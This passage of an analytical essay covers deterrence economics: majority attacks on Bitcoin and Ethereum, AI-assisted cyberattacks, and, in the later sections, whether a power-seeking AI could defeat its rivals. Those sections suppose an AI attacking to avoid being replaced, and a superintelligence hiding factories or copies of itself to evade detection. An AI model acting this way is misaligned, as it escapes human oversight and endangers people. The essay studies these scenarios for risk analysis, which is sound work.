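Suppose the attacker makes its purchases over one hour, and sellers wait another hour before delivering. The cheapest attack then uses 1.43 times the honest computing power (59% of the total) and takes about 14 blocks, so it costs 20P. An attacker with 51% of the total would also win eventually, but it would take so long that the attack would cost 59P. To deter the cheapest attack, P has to be more than 5% of V. Budish puts recent payments at about $250,000 a block, so the cheapest attack would cost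 only about $5 million.

A payment of 5% sounds small, but the network has to make it every ten minutes. Longer waits make deterrence cheaper, because the attacker has to outspend the network for longer:

| Time spent buying and waiting | Cost of the cheapest attack | Yearly payments that deter a $1 billion attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 11.7P | $4.5 trillion |
| 2 hours | 20P | $2.6 trillion |
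| 1 day | 174P | $301 billion |
| 1 week | 1,099P | $48 billion |

The ratio contest gives a similar cost for deterring a single attack. When decisiveness is very high, the defender has to spend nearly the full value of the prize. Bitcoin is much more expensive to defend because its defence doesn't last. Yesterday's computing work does little to stop an attacker who starts today, whereas a fort built this year still gives protection next year. In the two-hour case, the network spends about 70% of the prize in the time an attack would take, and it has to keep spending at that rate.

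Budish compares this with a bank, which has a few guards but can also call the police. The police can protect thousands of banks as long as robbers don't attack them all at once. Similarly, four countries could pool their forces to deter an attack on any one of them. Courts add the threat of prison. The United States spends about $300 billion a year on police, prisons and courts, which protect far more than payments. Deterring a $1 billion attack on Bitcoin through running costs alone would take nearly nine times as much in the two-hour case.

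An attack might also cost less than AtP, because the attacker collects the payments for its own blocks. These payments cover the whole cost if the attacker's costs are no higher than the honest miners', the puzzles don't become harder and the price of bitcoin doesn't fall, though Budish considers this case unrealistic.

*"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains* (2023) points out that an outside attacker needs more computing power than the whole network has, while insiders need only a little over half of what is already there. Each miner that changes sides strengthens the attack and weakens the defence by the same amount. Disloyal allies were so dangerous in Jackson and Nei's model for the same reason.

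### Putting the attacker's own capital at risk

When Budish wrote in July 2024, neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, had suffered a majority attack. If running costs were Bitcoin's only protection, someone would probably have used such an attack to steal from it by now. Smaller blockchains had suffered several. The largest reported theft was $18.6 million from Bitcoin Gold in May 2018, and in August 2020 an attacker replaced about 7,000 blocks of Ethereum Classic, roughly a day's worth. These figures come from press reports, which give few details.

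One likely reason is that an attack could destroy confidence in Bitcoin, and with it most of the value of the attacker's equipment. Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that are useless for almost anything else. Budish estimates that all the miners' equipment is worth about $12.5 billion, or 2,500 times the $5 million running cost of an attack. The attacker would bear this loss even if the attack succeeded, so it belongs to C, not L, in the first section's inequality.

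This protection works only if an attack would be a disaster for everyone. Honest owners would lose their savings, and an attacker could profit by betting on the collapse. In April 2024, investors held about $33 billion in Bitcoin futures, which allow such bets. Even if Bitcoin became worthless, an attacker would need to hold more than a third of these futures to cover a loss of $12.5 billion, but a smaller bet would still reduce the loss.

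A hostile government might attack Bitcoin just to make it collapse. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) cites an analysis by Harvey suggesting that a well-funded state could afford to control most of the network for a week. Making theft unprofitable may do little to deter such an attacker, since it doesn't need to steal anything.

An attacker may not need to buy equipment if it can bribe existing miners. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) puts the expected cost of an attack that rewrites about a day of transactions at $310 million, and the worst-case cost at $60 billion. A miner with a thousandth of the computing power has little effect on whether an attack succeeds and bears only a small part of the damage, so a modest bribe might win it over. Alliances face the same free-rider problem, and spreading the computing power among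 more miners makes it worse.

Ethereum now tries to put the attacker's capital at risk without a general collapse. Since September 2022, its participants have voted on new blocks in proportion to the money they have deposited, a system called proof of stake. A block needs the support of two thirds of the deposits. If two conflicting blocks both pass, participants holding at least one third of the deposits must have voted for both, and their signatures prove it. The software can then confiscate their deposits and leave everyone else's alone.

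This is deterrence by punishment, but without its usual weakness. A government may hesitate to retaliate, whereas software confiscates deposits automatically, so q should be close to 1. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, prove that it can work only under certain conditions:

| Are honest participants always online? | Is there a known limit on message delays? | Share of resources at which an attacker can escape targeted punishment |
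| --- | --- | --- |
| No | Yes | one half |
| Yes | No | one third |
| Yes | Yes | two thirds |

If honest participants can go offline, two equal groups might each build a record without hearing from the other. Someone who arrives later can't tell which group was honest, so any rule that punishes the attackers could equally punish their victims. If messages can take any length of time to arrive, attackers can withdraw their deposits before the honest participants find out about the attack.

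Confiscation can work when both problems are absent and the attacker holds less than two thirds of the deposits. The attacker loses at least one third of the total, which leaves it with less than one third. The honest participants then hold most of the remaining deposits and can agree on a corrected record. A larger attacker can block its own punishment, and Budish concludes that deterring it would probably take something outside the system, such as the law.

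Confiscation also does little against an attacker who only wants to stop the system. Anyone with more than a third of the deposits can halt Ethereum by not voting. Ethereum penalises computers slowly for not voting, because they may have broken down. Budish calculates that halting it for a day would cost the attacker only 0.09% of the value of the honest deposits, and halting it for a week would cost 4.68%.

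### Computer networks, where attempts are cheap

Most computer networks have nothing like Ethereum's deposits. An intruder can attack from another country, hide its identity, and lose little if the attack fails, so L is often close to zero. Deterrence then depends mostly on how much money and effort an attack takes and how likely it is to succeed, and artificial intelligence is changing both.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using security-testing software with cheap open AI models or illegally resold access to other models, which made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the tools gave the typical attacker no new abilities.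 CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) adds the NCSC's view that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

AI has lowered both the fixed cost of attack, k, and the unit cost, c. In the ratio contest with a prize of 100, cutting k from 4 to 1 and c from 1 to 0.5 raises the defence needed to deter an attack from 64 units to 162. If AI also halves the cost of each unit of defence, those 162 units cost the defender 81, which is still more than the original 64. The lower cost of defence offsets the attacker's lower unit cost but not its lower fixed cost.

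Defenders seem to be getting some of the benefit of AI. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. His example is the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, whose developers fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

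Cheaper attempts also let an attacker try more often. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes automated attempts on organisations' internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use. In Ebel and Mitra's model, if the cost of an attempt falls from a tenth of a breach's value to a hundredth, the chance of success below which the attacker gives up falls from 9.5% to 1% per attempt.

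That model assumes that each attempt is independent. If each had a 1% chance of success, at least one of a thousand attempts would almost certainly succeed. But repeating a known attack doesn't help against an organisation that has already fixed the flaw. If one organisation in ten still has the flaw, an attacker that tries the same attack a thousand times on one randomly chosen organisation still has only a 10% chance of success. Good practice, such as fixing known flaws, can therefore be very effective even when attempts are nearly free.

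Good practice may protect an organisation without deterring anyone, though. Suppose trying to exploit a flaw costs $50 per organisation and a break-in is worth $5,000. Attacking organisations at random is then profitable if more than 1% of them have the flaw. If AI cuts the cost to $5, the threshold falls to 0.1%. An organisation can protect itself by fixing the flaw, but the attempts will continue until almost every other organisation has fixed it too.

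The NCSC's evidence comes from reported incidents, but the agency's account doesn't include the number of incidents or an estimate of how many would have happened without AI. The evidence is also very recent. On 3 November, Martin wrote that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being discovered.

AI could soon raise the attacker's chance of success too. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which had no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC responded on 1 December by advising organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and fix flaws within hours. If attackers can cheaply find flaws that nobody else knows about, fixing known flaws will protect organisations less than it used to.

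### Whether one AI system could defeat the rest

In these attacks, people use AI against other people's systems. Some researchers worry about future AI systems that would plan attacks for purposes of their own. In a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first very capable, power-seeking system would disempower all its rivals or whether several would survive. Their model compares the time the first system needs to prepare an attack with the time its rival needs to prepare a defence. The rival also starts later, by a period they call the lag. The first system wins if

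attack time < lag + defence time

How quickly the systems develop doesn't matter, provided that both take equally long, because this time appears on both sides and cancels out.

Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat them as uncertain. The first two rows below are their examples, and the other two apply the same method with the same uncertainty as the second row. We can think of the numbers as average times in days:

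| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that one system defeats the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 6 | 3 | nearly 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 25 | 30 | 3 | 32% |
| 30 | 30 | 3 | 75% |

Increasing the lag from 15 to 30 days changes the outcome from near-certain survival to probable defeat. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that attacks will take less time to prepare than defences, and also less time than the lag. Either condition would be enough for the first system to win. They rely partly on Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that attackers have the advantage when neither side has searched much for software flaws. That finding also comes from a model, and nobody has measured the lag or the time needed to prepare attacks or defences for systems like these.

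The simple version of the model also leaves out most of what makes deterrence possible. The first system attacks as soon as it can, loses nothing by doing so, and always succeeds against a rival without a defence. In the first section's inequality, C is 0 and p is either 0 or 1. A later version lets each system choose between attacking, defending and pursuing other goals. The system that started later can then attack too, but it wins only if its attack time plus the lag is shorter than its rival's defence time.

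Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer if several AI systems survived rather than one. If each system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, a single winner would bring a 90% chance of disaster, while about a tenth of a large population of systems would share those values. But this assumes that the systems succeed or fail independently. If every developer uses the same flawed training method, perhaps none of the systems will share our values. A defensive coalition has the same weakness if its members might all fail to help for the same reason.

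Whether defence can keep up probably also depends on the kind of attack. In biology, attackers may have a large advantage, because someone might create a dangerous pathogen before others could detect it and produce a vaccine. In computer security, AI can help attackers find flaws, but it can also help defenders fix them or prove that a program has none. It is harder to say who gains in persuasion, since AI could both spread and expose false claims. Physical defence depends heavily on the weapons and on how quickly each side can build them. Most of this technology doesn't exist yet, and experts could reasonably disagree about all of these judgements.

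Several imperfect defences can work well together if an attacker has to get past them all. If three independent layers each stop 80% of attacks, fewer than 1% get through. But strong computer security doesn't stop an attacker that can succeed by using a pathogen instead.

The law may put defenders at a further disadvantage. An AI system that protects a company can't legally hack into other people's computers to stop an intruder, while the intruder can break into computers regardless of the law. But a lawful system may have access to public money, official cooperation and other resources that an unlawful one would have to steal.

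### Detection and its limits

One hopeful argument is that many powerful agents could coexist if each expected the others to notice and punish an attack. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell study opponents of this kind in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. A covert adversary is willing to cheat, but not if it is too likely to get caught.

Let g be the chance that others detect an attack in time to stop it, and H the harm they then do to the attacker. If the attack costs nothing else, it is unprofitable when

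g > V/(V + H)

If V is 100 and H is 400, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter an attack. A large attack may easily carry that much risk. If it has 12 stages, each with an independent 2% chance of discovery, others will detect it about 22% of the time. The security writer Richard Bejtlich observed in 2009 that people are more likely to notice larger intrusions. An attack that needs many human helpers is riskier still, since any of them might reveal it.

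Early detection combines denial and punishment, because it both stops the attack and exposes the attacker to harm. Somebody must be able to carry out the punishment, though this doesn't require a world government, and the attacker must have something to lose.

Critics reply that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything, might not meet those conditions. It could hide factories or copies of itself from rivals, perhaps underground or in space. If this reduced H from 400 to 25, the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 20% to 80%. It might also invent weapons that nobody knew how to look for. If each of the 12 stages had only a 0.5% chance of discovery, the chance of detecting the attack would be less than 6%.

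But building hidden factories takes time, and rivals might detect that too, perhaps with the help of their own superintelligent systems. The critics' case is therefore strongest if one system is far ahead, which is also when Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model predicts a single winner. Neither side has data, because no such system has ever faced rivals like these. The formula can only be used to work out what would have to be true for detection to deter an attack.

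Weaker systems could be hard to deter for a different reason. A system that expects its developer to replace it within months may have little to gain by waiting, so S is low. Like Japan's leaders in 1941, it might attack despite a poor chance of success because peace looks even worse. Its attack would be easier to defeat than a superintelligence's, but good defences might not deter it from trying.

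### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States may want to act before a rival has a superintelligence, rather than rely on their defences afterwards. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another from trying to dominate the world through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that seems likely to achieve this. The sabotage could range from secret cyberattacks that spoil a model's training to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

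Suppose a state would gain 100 from a successful project that costs it 30. If rivals have an 80% chance of stopping the project, its expected value is −10, so the state has no reason to begin. The threat of being stopped deters the state even if its rivals threaten no further punishment. This threat may be easier to believe than one of nuclear retaliation, because the rivals would be acting to prevent their own defeat rather than avenge it.

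But it requires data centres to remain vulnerable. If better security cut the rivals' chance of stopping the project from 80% to 60%, the project would be worth 10 and the state would go ahead. The added security would have the same effect as the shield in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, which weakened the retaliation that kept the peace. Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI companies to protect their models from theft by terrorists, but some of the same precautions could make sabotage by states harder.

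Rivals must also be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one before it is finished. The threat fails if they act too late, but acting too early may destroy a harmless project and start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more openness about data centres, clear warnings about how a conflict would escalate, and building AI facilities far from cities. They acknowledge that it will be difficult to agree on thresholds for action and to monitor rivals' projects.

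The argument rests mainly on an analogy with nuclear weapons, and the history of nuclear programmes gives the argument mixed support. States sometimes sabotage a rival's most dangerous projects, as Israel did when it bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. But in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964.
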